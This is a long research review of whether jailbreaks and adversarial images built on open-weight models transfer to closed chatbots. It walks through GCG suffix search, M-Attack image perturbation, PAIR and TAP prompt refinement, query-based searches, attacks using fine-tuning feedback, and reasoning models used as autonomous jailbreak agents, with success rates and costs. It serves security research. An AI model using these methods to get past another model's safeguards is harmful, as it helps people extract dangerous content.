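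Some of the success within the Qwen family may have come from the larger models obeying the attacker's plain request, rather than from the optimised tokens. Without adversarial tokens, that request already succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack cases and 20% in the banking cases, though hardly ever in the other two settings. Plain requests may also explain some of Gemini's 7.7% success rate, which Hofer and colleagues suggest could mean that Gemini shares more weaknesses with Qwen than the other closed models do.

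The search was also fairly weak. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient with random choices of token, the attack did about as well on Qwen3-4B (roughly 33% against 25%, in the Slack and office cases). They used only one source model, and they acknowledge that optimising on several at once, as Zou and colleagues tried in 2023, might improve transfer. So the rates below 2% are good evidence that an ordinary GCG string from a small open model fails on these products, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with several large surrogates and a better optimiser would fail.

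### Gibberish suffixes and readable prompts

Two of the studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time in one and 20.8% in the other. The studies differ in what the attacker wanted, how success was judged, and the kind of text used. Wu and colleagues began with readable prompts from a language model they had trained for the purpose. One prompt presents a question about tax fraud as research for a compliance report. They then used gradients on Qwen2.5-14B to adjust the embeddings of the request's own words and of 20 extra tokens, and converted each adjusted embedding to the nearest real token. The resulting prompts are readable but contain some odd tokens.

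Before optimisation, the same prompts succeeded on between 15.7% and 35.4% of attempts on six open models. Gradient optimisation on Qwen2.5-14B raised success rates on those models by about 20 to 28 percentage points. The comparison covers only open models, so the 20.8% success rate on Claude could come largely from the prompts' readable wording.

These rates should be treated with caution because the classifier that judged the answers did not see the requests, so it could count an unsafe-sounding reply that didn't help the attacker. Wu and colleagues also produced two versions of each attack. One search favoured stable, high-scoring inputs, and the other favoured inputs where a small change made a large difference to the score. Attacks from the second search were weaker on the source model but transferred better to every target (25.5% against 16.1% on Claude). This is in tension with the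 finding by Angell and colleagues that an attack's strength on the source model helps predict its success elsewhere, although they compared many jailbreaks rather than two search methods. On Mistral-7B, attacks from the second search succeeded 53.1% of the time when built on Qwen and 34.9% when built on Mistral itself. One would expect the reverse, so the result needs repeating.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the best transfer to recent models. Its attacks contain an invented earlier conversation that prepares the model for the final request. The researchers evolved these conversations on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. As in the Qwen experiment, they kept only attacks that had worked on the source model, in this case the 40 that scored 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. They then replayed these word for word on closed models. The paper describes the success rates on GPT-4o mini,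 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash as high, but its two averages across a pair of Claude models were only 16.2% and 6.2%.

The 21% on Grok is harder to interpret. Shukla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B only to choose among 70 known jailbreaks. Their algorithm tried the jailbreaks on that model and gradually favoured the ones that worked, and they then drew jailbreaks for Grok in the same proportions. Some of the 70 encode the request, for instance as octal numbers, so this isn't purely a test of readable prompts. The requests were also unusually effective without a jailbreak. On average, 15 open models gave harmful answers to 44% of them. Without the equivalent figure for Grok, we can't tell how much the jailbreaks contributed. The researchers call the test preliminary and say the results varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

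Readable prompts don't always transfer. PAIR and TAP, which use one language model to keep rewriting a readable prompt to get past another, were among the attacks that scored 0% on GPT-5 in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*. Hofer and colleagues found that blunt commands posing as a system override often took control of Qwen3-4B on the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. They also cite a public competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen failed on every closed model.

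Readable prompts probably transfer better than gibberish in general, because they depend less on the quirks of one model. But none of these results comes from a test that built both kinds of prompt on the same open model for the same requests, sent them to the same recent closed model, and scored the responses with the same judge. The open model may also have contributed little to a readable prompt, since a person could have written something similar and tried it directly on the closed model.

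### Why have the success rates fallen?

Preference optimisation could explain the decline only if later models had more of it or a better kind, because it didn't protect GPT-3.5. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this.

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. The Qwen results give a rough idea of how much this helps. On the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length, 21.7% of the single-case strings and 22.3% of the universal ones worked, compared with 24.4% and 29.6% on the ordinary version. That improvement is modest, far from enough to bring the rate below 2%. Training a model to use its reasoning specifically to check for attacks might help more. Still, reasoning can't have started the decline, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer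 without it and already resisted nearly all of Xu and colleagues' attacks.

Filters around the model could also lower the rates, and Shukla and colleagues give such filters as a reason closed products are hard to evaluate. A filter for dangerous content is a less likely explanation for the failed prompt injections, since an instruction to send a harmless email contains nothing dangerous. But a filter for gibberish or hidden instructions could have stopped them.

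Blocking known strings explains very little, because the researchers built new strings for each study. Training a model to resist that type of string could explain more. *Snare* (2026) tested a defence that uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In all three model families it tested, suffixes built on the original model worked well on that model, but their success rate fell to zero on the fine-tuned copy. A company could do something similar between two versions of a product, and its customers would notice only that old attacks had stopped working.

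That result also complicates the idea that attacks fail because closed models are now less closely related to the surrogates, since a fine-tuned copy is about as close a relative as a model can have. The idea fits the Qwen results, where success stayed above 20% within the family, even on models with more than 50 times as many weights as the source, but collapsed outside it. The idea fits *JailBound* less well, because attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse on Qwen2.5-7B (41.9%) than on Gemma (43.9%) or Mistral (44.4%). *SALSA* also broke GPT-3.5 Turbo with suffixes from three families of open model, so the attack didn't need Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers.

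Several of these causes may act together, and a success rate doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose that two of 100 attacks on a closed product succeed. A filter may have stopped 90 of them and the model refused eight of the other ten, or there may have been no filter and the model refused 98. An outsider would see the same result in both cases, but in the first, 20% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, so it would be far more exposed if someone switched the filter off. Comparing versions of a product is no more informative, because a new version may change the training, the reasoning and the filters all at once.

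Outsiders can vary one of these causes because OpenAI's API lets users choose how much GPT-5 reasons. Hofer and colleagues used the medium setting. Sending the same strings at every setting would show how much reasoning helps GPT-5 resist them. OpenAI could also run the strings with its filters off, and on copies of the model saved before and after preference optimisation.

Open models from the same companies offer another partial test, because people can run them without a filter. One of the best jailbreaks in the collection used by Shukla and colleagues produced harmful answers 73% of the time on average across their 15 open models, but only 6% on gpt-oss-20B. That model's protection was in its weights, but it was narrow. When the selection algorithm could choose among all 70 jailbreaks, it found others that raised the model's rate to 49%.

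## Do adversarial images built on open models work on closed ones?

Adversarial images built on open models often make closed models, including models released in 2026, misdescribe the images. It is less clear that such images can make closed models comply with harmful requests. The clearest reported successes are on models from 2024, and the largest study of open models found almost no transfer.

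### Why images are easier to attack than text

A digital photo stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and an attacker can adjust them in small steps along the gradient, which isn't possible with tokens. An image also gives the attacker far more to adjust. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are at most about 10^100 possible 20-token suffixes and about 10^2,000,000 possible 512-by-512-pixel images.

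Open and closed models may also process images in similar ways. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, usually starts with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into an embedding. A smaller network, the connector, converts the embedding into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. CLIP, a widely used type of encoder with public weights, was trained on captioned pictures to give each picture an embedding close to that of its caption. Companies rarely disclose which encoder a closed model uses, but one trained on similar data for a similar purpose may share CLIP's weaknesses.

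### Moving one picture towards another

The attacker chooses a photo to alter, say of a dog, and a target picture, say of a pizza. The search then solves this problem:

maximise the cosine similarity of (embedding of the altered photo, embedding of the target), while changing no pixel value by more than ε

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. If embeddings had only two numbers, say (4, 1) for the dog and (1, 4) for the pizza, their similarity would be 0.47. If small changes to the pixels moved the dog photo's embedding to (2, 4), the similarity would rise to 0.98, though a person would still see a dog. Researchers usually set ε to 16, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136.

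The search needs only an encoder, with no language model and no access to the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, ran it on three CLIP encoders at once, for 300 steps. At each step, their method, M-Attack, does the following:

1. Crop a random part of the altered photo and of the target, each at least half the original, and enlarge both to full size.
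2. Compute the similarity of the two crops on each encoder and take the average.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the average, without going beyond the limit of 16.

The cropping made the attack transfer. Without it, the altered photos reached the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but worked worst on the closed models. Zou and colleagues had seen similar overfitting in their longer GCG runs.

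### Making a model misdescribe a picture

If this attack works, a model asked what the dog photo shows will describe a pizza. A jailbreak image also has to overcome the model's refusal training, which this harmless question doesn't trigger, so we can't infer much about jailbreaks from a high success rate at misdescription. Misdescription can still do harm, for example when a program acts on the model's description.

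In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested adversarial images built on several open models against Google's Bard. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded on 22% of image descriptions, and Li and colleagues report that Bard rejected 5% of the images.

Li and colleagues compared M-Attack with that method on 100 images. A year later, an overlapping team repeated the comparison on newer models and added an improved version, M-Attack-V2 (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*). The table gives success rates in per cent, all with a pixel limit of 16.

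| Closed model | Method of Dong and colleagues | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 78 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 29 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 40 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 85 | 97 |

The "over 90%" in the 2025 paper's full title is M-Attack's success rate on three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 (95%) and o1 (94%). The attack succeeded 37% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model tested.

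These rates come from a lenient test. The closed model describes both the altered photo and the target picture, and a language model scores how similar the two descriptions are. Any score above 0.3 counts as a success. The researchers also checked the descriptions against keywords people had chosen for each target. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images but every keyword for only 13%. For M-Attack-V2, the corresponding figures are 69% and 20% on GPT-6 Astra, and 99% and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

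Between the two tests, M-Attack became much less effective on OpenAI's models and much more effective on Anthropic's. The tests used different judges, which could explain some of the change. But the share of descriptions with at least one keyword also fell from 82% on GPT-4o to 51% on GPT-6 Astra, and rose from 31% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic may have adopted an encoder that is more like CLIP, or one that picks up finer detail, but outsiders can't check either possibility.

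Zhao and colleagues improved M-Attack after finding a fault in its gradients. Many encoders cut an image into a fixed grid of small squares, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square, and so changes the gradient. Even crops that overlapped heavily gave almost unrelated gradients, so successive steps of M-Attack changed the image in inconsistent ways. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. It also aims at a few pictures similar to the target, not just the target itself, and uses four CLIP encoders. Adding two more open models raised the success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

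An attack's success depends heavily on how much it is allowed to change the image. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit from 16 to 8, M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a limit of 4, it was 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack they tested on the two GPT-6 models was weak at a limit of 4.

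Reasoning before answering gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images as well as text. In some cases o3 flagged the image as odd but still described the target. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart share image-processing parts, so longer reasoning starts from the same wrong information.

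Other groups have had similar results on closed models from 2026:

- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With 1,000 pairs of images for each model, it is a larger test than the others.
- *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.
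- *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models misdescribing altered images in their ordinary browser versions. In one example, all three describe a picture of a pizza as elephants. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the attack works there.

The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the test with 1,000 pairs, a rival method, MPCAttack, did better on average than M-Attack-V2, but Zhao and colleagues found the reverse when both methods used the same kinds of surrogate. Their paper also gives two different scores for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, 60% in the main comparison and 68% in a test of the method's components.

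### Making a model comply with a harmful request

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that adversarial images could make open models produce toxic text every time, given the models' weights. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such images transfer, using more than 40 open vision-language models. They searched for a single image that would work with many requests, using the same kind of loss as GCG. They ran the search on each of 30 models separately, then on three groups of eight models, using all eight in a group at once. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

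Every image jailbroke every model it was built on, but almost none had any effect on other models, even when the source and target shared an encoder or a language model. Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests why the images didn't transfer. With so many pixels to adjust, the search may exploit a separate weakness in each model without having to find one they share.

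The exceptions were nearly identical models. The researchers tested one model's image on versions that had started from the same weights but trained on extra data. The image raised the harmfulness score on these versions from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Images built on eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well as a direct attack. But eight weren't enough when the target's developers had first trained the connector separately, with the language model held fixed.

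Schaeffer and colleagues didn't attack any closed models, and they explicitly don't claim that transfer is impossible. Two papers report that images built on open models do transfer to closed ones. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) built images on the open model Qwen-VL, letting each pixel value change by up to 32, twice the usual limit. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator to turn each harmful request into its own adversarial image. They trained one copy of the generator for each of four open models, then sent each copy's images to a matching closed model.

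| Study | Open surrogate | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing No Evil* | Qwen-VL | GPT-4o | 17.0% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Qwen-VL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Qwen-VL | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% |
| Xiang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4o | 55.2% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.1% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | Qwen-VL-Max | 51.2% |
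| Xiang and colleagues | GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | 61.2% |

The *Seeing No Evil* figures are averages over four sets of requests, and the rates varied widely between sets. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they ranged from 11.4% to 58.7%. Both papers tested GPT-4o with requests from AdvBench. *Seeing No Evil* reports a rate of 18.5%, and Xiang and colleagues report 55.2%. The two attacks used different surrogates, judges and kinds of picture, any of which could account for the gap. Xiang and colleagues' table of closed models has no control with an ordinary picture, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial pictures added.

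Xiang and colleagues chose surrogates that they expected to resemble the targets. Three of them come from the same developer as their target. MiniGPT-4 isn't an OpenAI model, but they paired it with GPT-4o because earlier researchers had used it to attack that model. That pair did better than two of the three with a shared developer, so the results don't show that a shared developer makes transfer easier. They do report that random pairings worked less well than their own.

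The researchers mainly studied an attacker who doesn't care which chatbot gives the answer. They found that 86.8% of the requests worked on at least one of the four closed models. If success on each model were independent of success on the others, the figure would be about 95%, so some requests must be hard to get past all four. The rate was only 69.5% with four separately trained generators. The researchers raised it by training the generators together and gradually concentrating each one on the requests it already handled best. A company can't lower this attacker's success rate much by protecting only its own model.

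There is less evidence about newer closed models. *PHANTOM* (2026) compares several of them on a large collection of attacks that use images and text, and finds the Claude Opus models about as robust as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT models less robust. We can't tell from this ranking how much of the attacks' success came from images built on open models. In Zhao and colleagues' misdescription tests, by contrast, Claude was far easier to fool than GPT. The two studies tested different model versions, but the contrast is a further reason not to treat robustness against one attack goal as a measure of robustness against the other.

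### Do these attacks change the input or the model's representations?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. This distinction could explain why some attacks transfer and others don't.

The paper estimates how poorly attacks on representations should transfer between two models that give identical outputs, if the internal numbers of one are a random rotation of the other's. A change to the internal numbers that does the most damage to the first model pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. On average, the size of its effect on the second model, as a share of its effect on the first, is about

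√(2 ÷ (π × H))

where H is how many numbers the representation contains. For H = 4,096, a common size for a small language model, this is 1.2%. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't predict transfer rates.

The researchers count adversarial images as attacks on representations because the language model receives the connector's output, not the pixels. They found that no two of the open models they compared represented images similarly just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the numbers there directly, the attacks did transfer. Text suffixes also transferred between models of this type, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. These results suggest that the connector stops image jailbreaks from transferring, which is consistent with Schaeffer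 and colleagues' finding that transfer failed when the connector had been trained differently.

The theory may still hold even though images built on CLIP made Claude Sonnet 5.5 misdescribe them 97% of the time. It allows transfer where representations match, and they may match at the encoder even if they don't after the connector. Encoders trained to recognise the contents of pictures probably represent pizzas in fairly similar ways. The closed model's connector already handles embeddings of real pizzas, so it can handle an altered photo with a pizza-like embedding in the same way. A jailbreak image has no such everyday equivalent. The search finds pixel values that make one particular language model comply through one particular connector, and a different connector may turn the same image into something harmless.

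The successful jailbreaks of closed models are harder to explain. The method that Xiang and colleagues build on starts from a picture suited to the request's scenario, so some of the effect may come from what the picture shows, much as readable prompts seem to transfer better than gibberish. *Seeing No Evil* may have gained from its larger pixel limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues found little transfer even with an enormous number of possible images to search. Some closed models may also lack a separate connector, and the experiments behind the theory covered only models that have one.

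Outsiders can't strictly test this account on closed models because they can't measure the models' representations. Whether an image transfers or fails, the result can be explained afterward by saying that the representations did or didn't match. For a better test, researchers could use open models. They could build misdescription images and jailbreak images on the same surrogates, with the same pixel limit, and try both on models with similar encoders but different connectors. If the account is right, the misdescriptions should transfer and the jailbreaks should mostly fail.

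## Do attackers need open weights to break closed models?

Researchers have broken many closed models without open weights, using jailbreaks written by hand, prompts written by other chatbots, and the probabilities and error figures that companies' services report. Open models still make some of these attacks cheaper or harder to detect. They also give many attackers less reason to target closed models, because anyone can download a capable open model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

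### Searching without gradients

GCG needs gradients only to shortlist token swaps. It then chooses among them by measuring how likely each swap makes the attacker's desired reply. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) took this measurement from a closed model in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. They could do this because OpenAI's API reported the probabilities of some tokens.

At each step, the researchers used an open model, Mistral 7B, to score 8,192 altered prompts, then sent the most promising 32 to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a given text. They tried to make it output 574 harmful strings word for word. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80 in API fees. For 28% of the strings, a simple starting prompt was enough and the search wasn't needed.

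Mistral had no safety training, so it would have been a poor surrogate for building a transferable jailbreak, but here it was only a helper that ranked candidate strings. A helper's ranking only has to be a little better than chance, because the shortlisted strings are then tested on the target. In a test on open models, strings built on Vicuna-13B alone never made Vicuna-7B produce the exact text intended. When Vicuna-13B was used to shortlist strings and Vicuna-7B to choose among them, 38.8% of attempts succeeded.

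Hayase and colleagues also tried a version with no helper, which picks tokens at random and concentrates on the position where a first trial swap reduced the loss most. On Vicuna-7B it outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. With gradients, the same search needed about half as many queries as GCG, so gradients help but aren't necessary. Hofer and colleagues later got a similar result when they replaced GCG's gradient with random choices. *Claudini* expects little misuse of its optimisers because they need gradients, but these results make that less reassuring.

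Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked OpenAI's models without an open model. They wrote a long prompt by hand, refined it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and added a 25-token suffix. Their program changed a few suffix tokens at random and kept the change if it made the reply more likely to begin with "Sure". The table gives success rates in per cent on 50 requests. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only those with full marks counted as successes.

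| Closed model | Handwritten prompt alone | With the searched suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 |

The attack's success depended heavily on the handwritten prompt. The researchers had to rewrite it for GPT-4o because the original scored 0% and adding a random search barely helped. An attacker who had used only the original prompt would have concluded that GPT-4o was robust.

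Anthropic's API didn't provide token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes they had found on GPT-4. These succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0% to Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. So an attacker can use one closed model as the surrogate for another. The prompts also contained the handwritten text, and the researchers made several tries per request, so these rates don't show how much the suffix contributed.

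They had a simpler option for Claude, because Anthropic's API let customers write the opening words of the model's reply. Using this with the handwritten prompt scored 100% on every Claude model they tested, without any search, although the judge made several mistakes on Claude 2.1.

### Feedback from a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The service reports how far the model's answers are from the examples, so customers can tell whether the training is working. That figure is close to the loss an attacker wants to minimise. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used it to build prompt injections against Google's Gemini models. The injections succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on a standard benchmark, far more often than the strings Hofer and colleagues transferred from a small Qwen model to closed models,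 although the tasks and the Gemini versions differed.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about their attack in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted the settings the attack relied on. OpenAI had already limited the probabilities its API revealed, in September 2023 and again in March 2024. According to Hayase and colleagues, attackers could still work around the second change, but doing so made the attack significantly more expensive.

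A company can therefore weaken these attacks by changing its service, but it can't change weights that people have already downloaded. Such changes also hurt honest customers, who use the same figures to debug their own work. Labunets and colleagues regard this as a basic trade-off, because the training feedback that helps a developer also helps an attacker.

### Prompts written by other models

A chatbot can write jailbreaks for another chatbot. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) describes an attack called PAIR, in which one model writes a readable prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model uses the score to improve the prompt. The attack needs no probabilities or gradients from either model. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the prompts and could send the target at most 90 for each harmful request.

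Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten popular jailbreak templates shared on a website and GCG strings built on Vicuna. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, refined on the target itself | 51 | 48 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
| Ten popular human templates, average | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| PAIR, refined on Vicuna and sent on | 52 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
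| GCG, built on Vicuna and sent on | 57 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows cover only prompts that had worked on Vicuna, so they slightly overstate transfer. Even so, the GCG strings did well only on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4 and Gemini, access to the target's answers helped far more than access to Vicuna's weights. The true rates may be higher throughout, because the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks when tested against human readers.

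*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) improved on PAIR with a method called TAP. TAP generates several variations of a prompt at once, discards those that have drifted from the request, and continues with the best. Vicuna-13B wrote the prompts, and GPT-4, a closed model, judged them. TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 requests to GPT-4o, with an average of about 16 queries each, and on 60% to Claude 3 Opus, with an average of about 116.

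Mehrotra and colleagues also sent GCG strings built on Vicuna to the closed models. None of the 50 worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Four worked on GPT-3.5 (8%), compared with the 57% Chao and colleagues found. The two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, different requests and different judges, so it isn't clear which difference caused the gap.

The same experiment allows a fairly direct comparison of readable prompts and gibberish GCG strings, because the surrogate, requests and judge were the same for both. Of 49 readable prompts that TAP had refined on Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, seven on GPT-4 and four on Claude 3 Opus. None of the GCG strings worked on any of these models. This is good evidence that readable prompts transferred better to the closed models of 2023 and 2024. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models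 against GCG strings, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP include detailed instructions for the model that writes the attack prompts. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, asked whether newer models need so much help. They gave four reasoning models a system message with instructions to jailbreak a target model, then left each one to hold a ten-turn conversation with the target. Two of the four, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, have open weights, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini are closed.

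The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats it without explanation. The figure means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest harm score in at least one of 36 conversations, one for each pairing of four attackers with nine targets. If each conversation had an independent 9.4% chance of success, about 97% of requests would still succeed at least once.

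The results for single targets are more useful. The next table shows the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers got the highest score.

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 61.4% |
| o4-mini (closed) | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (closed) | 2.9% |

When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them, so the conversations greatly raised the success rate against every target listed except Claude. Claude's 2.9% is two requests out of 70. TAP had succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude 3 Opus about a year earlier, but with a different judge and different requests. Using another model to write attacks therefore does not guarantee success against a well-defended target.

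The most and least successful attackers were both open models. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring response from at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 did so on 12.9%. Qwen3 often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes drifted from its task and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the closed attackers, Grok reached 87.1% and Gemini 71.4%, so someone using Grok could have done nearly as well without open weights.

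Using an open-weight model to write jailbreaks still has practical advantages. Google could spot customers who use Gemini for this, or train the next version to refuse, whereas nobody oversees a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on someone's own machine. An attacker can also train an open model to write jailbreaks. The survey cites work in which models with only a billion weights, trained to elicit particular behaviour, jailbroke much larger models. Without open weights, the attacker would have to train a language model from scratch, even if only a small one, or rely on a company's fine-tuning service.

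### Jailbreaks written by people

The human templates in the comparison by Chao and colleagues averaged only 3% on GPT-4, but they were ready-made prompts that OpenAI could have read too. People who tailor their prompts to a particular model do better. The prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests before any search began. An attack like this costs little in API fees but takes a skilled person's time, which jailbreak papers rarely measure.

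CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 attack that relied on prompts and didn't require the model's weights. The target was Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A researcher at Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, took a week to talk the model into dropping its restrictions and then producing instructions for bombs and chemical weapons.

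Someone without that skill can try other people's jailbreaks. Shukla and colleagues had a learning algorithm choose among 70 known jailbreaks, and it reached average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open models. They also found that having a language model rewrite a request in technical language raised success by up to 26% on average.

An open model mainly gives attackers a place to practice. Testing all 70 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take 70,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues' algorithm needs only roughly one query per request, but its training set contained about 9,000 harmful requests. Someone who sent those to a closed model would risk losing their account long before finding the best jailbreak. On a downloaded model, they can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, then send the closed model only the prompts that worked. The 21% success rate on Grok suggests that such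 practice can be an imperfect guide to what works on a closed model.

### What do real attackers use?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics. Researchers choose methods that are interesting or produce clean measurements, but criminals have no reason to do so. Hyrum Anderson, the second author, later helped develop TAP, an attack that fits this argument because it doesn't use gradients.

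In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues say they searched for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the software had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found decades-old evasion techniques.

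Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so a low query count may have taken a lot of human time. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the fewest resources, and that researchers should count human effort among those resources.

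Later work has mostly agreed:

- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had called "real-world". In some of them, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. The tests of ChatGPT and Bard by Zou and colleagues fit the same description.
- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.
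- *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises a complication. An attacker could run a search much like GCG but choose the changes at random instead of computing gradients.

That last point matters for chatbots because Hayase et al. and Andriushchenko et al. both did this. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still use an optimiser.

None of this work shows whether criminals have used suffixes from open models to attack closed chatbots. Apruzzese and colleagues did their search before GCG existed, and the two most recent papers are about other kinds of software. A slide near the end of the talk gives the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

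The argument about effort does apply to chatbots, though. GCG can take more than an hour per request, and the resulting string might well fail on the real target. TAP needed about 16 queries to get an answer from GPT-4o. Someone who only wants the answer would have little reason to choose GCG, unless they wanted a string they could reuse on many requests or insert in other people's documents.

### Why absence of evidence is weak evidence here

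AI companies sometimes publish cases of misuse they have found. According to CBS News, Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported accounts involved in misuse. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. Such disclosures are the most direct evidence about misuse of closed models, but they are poor evidence of where a jailbreak came from.

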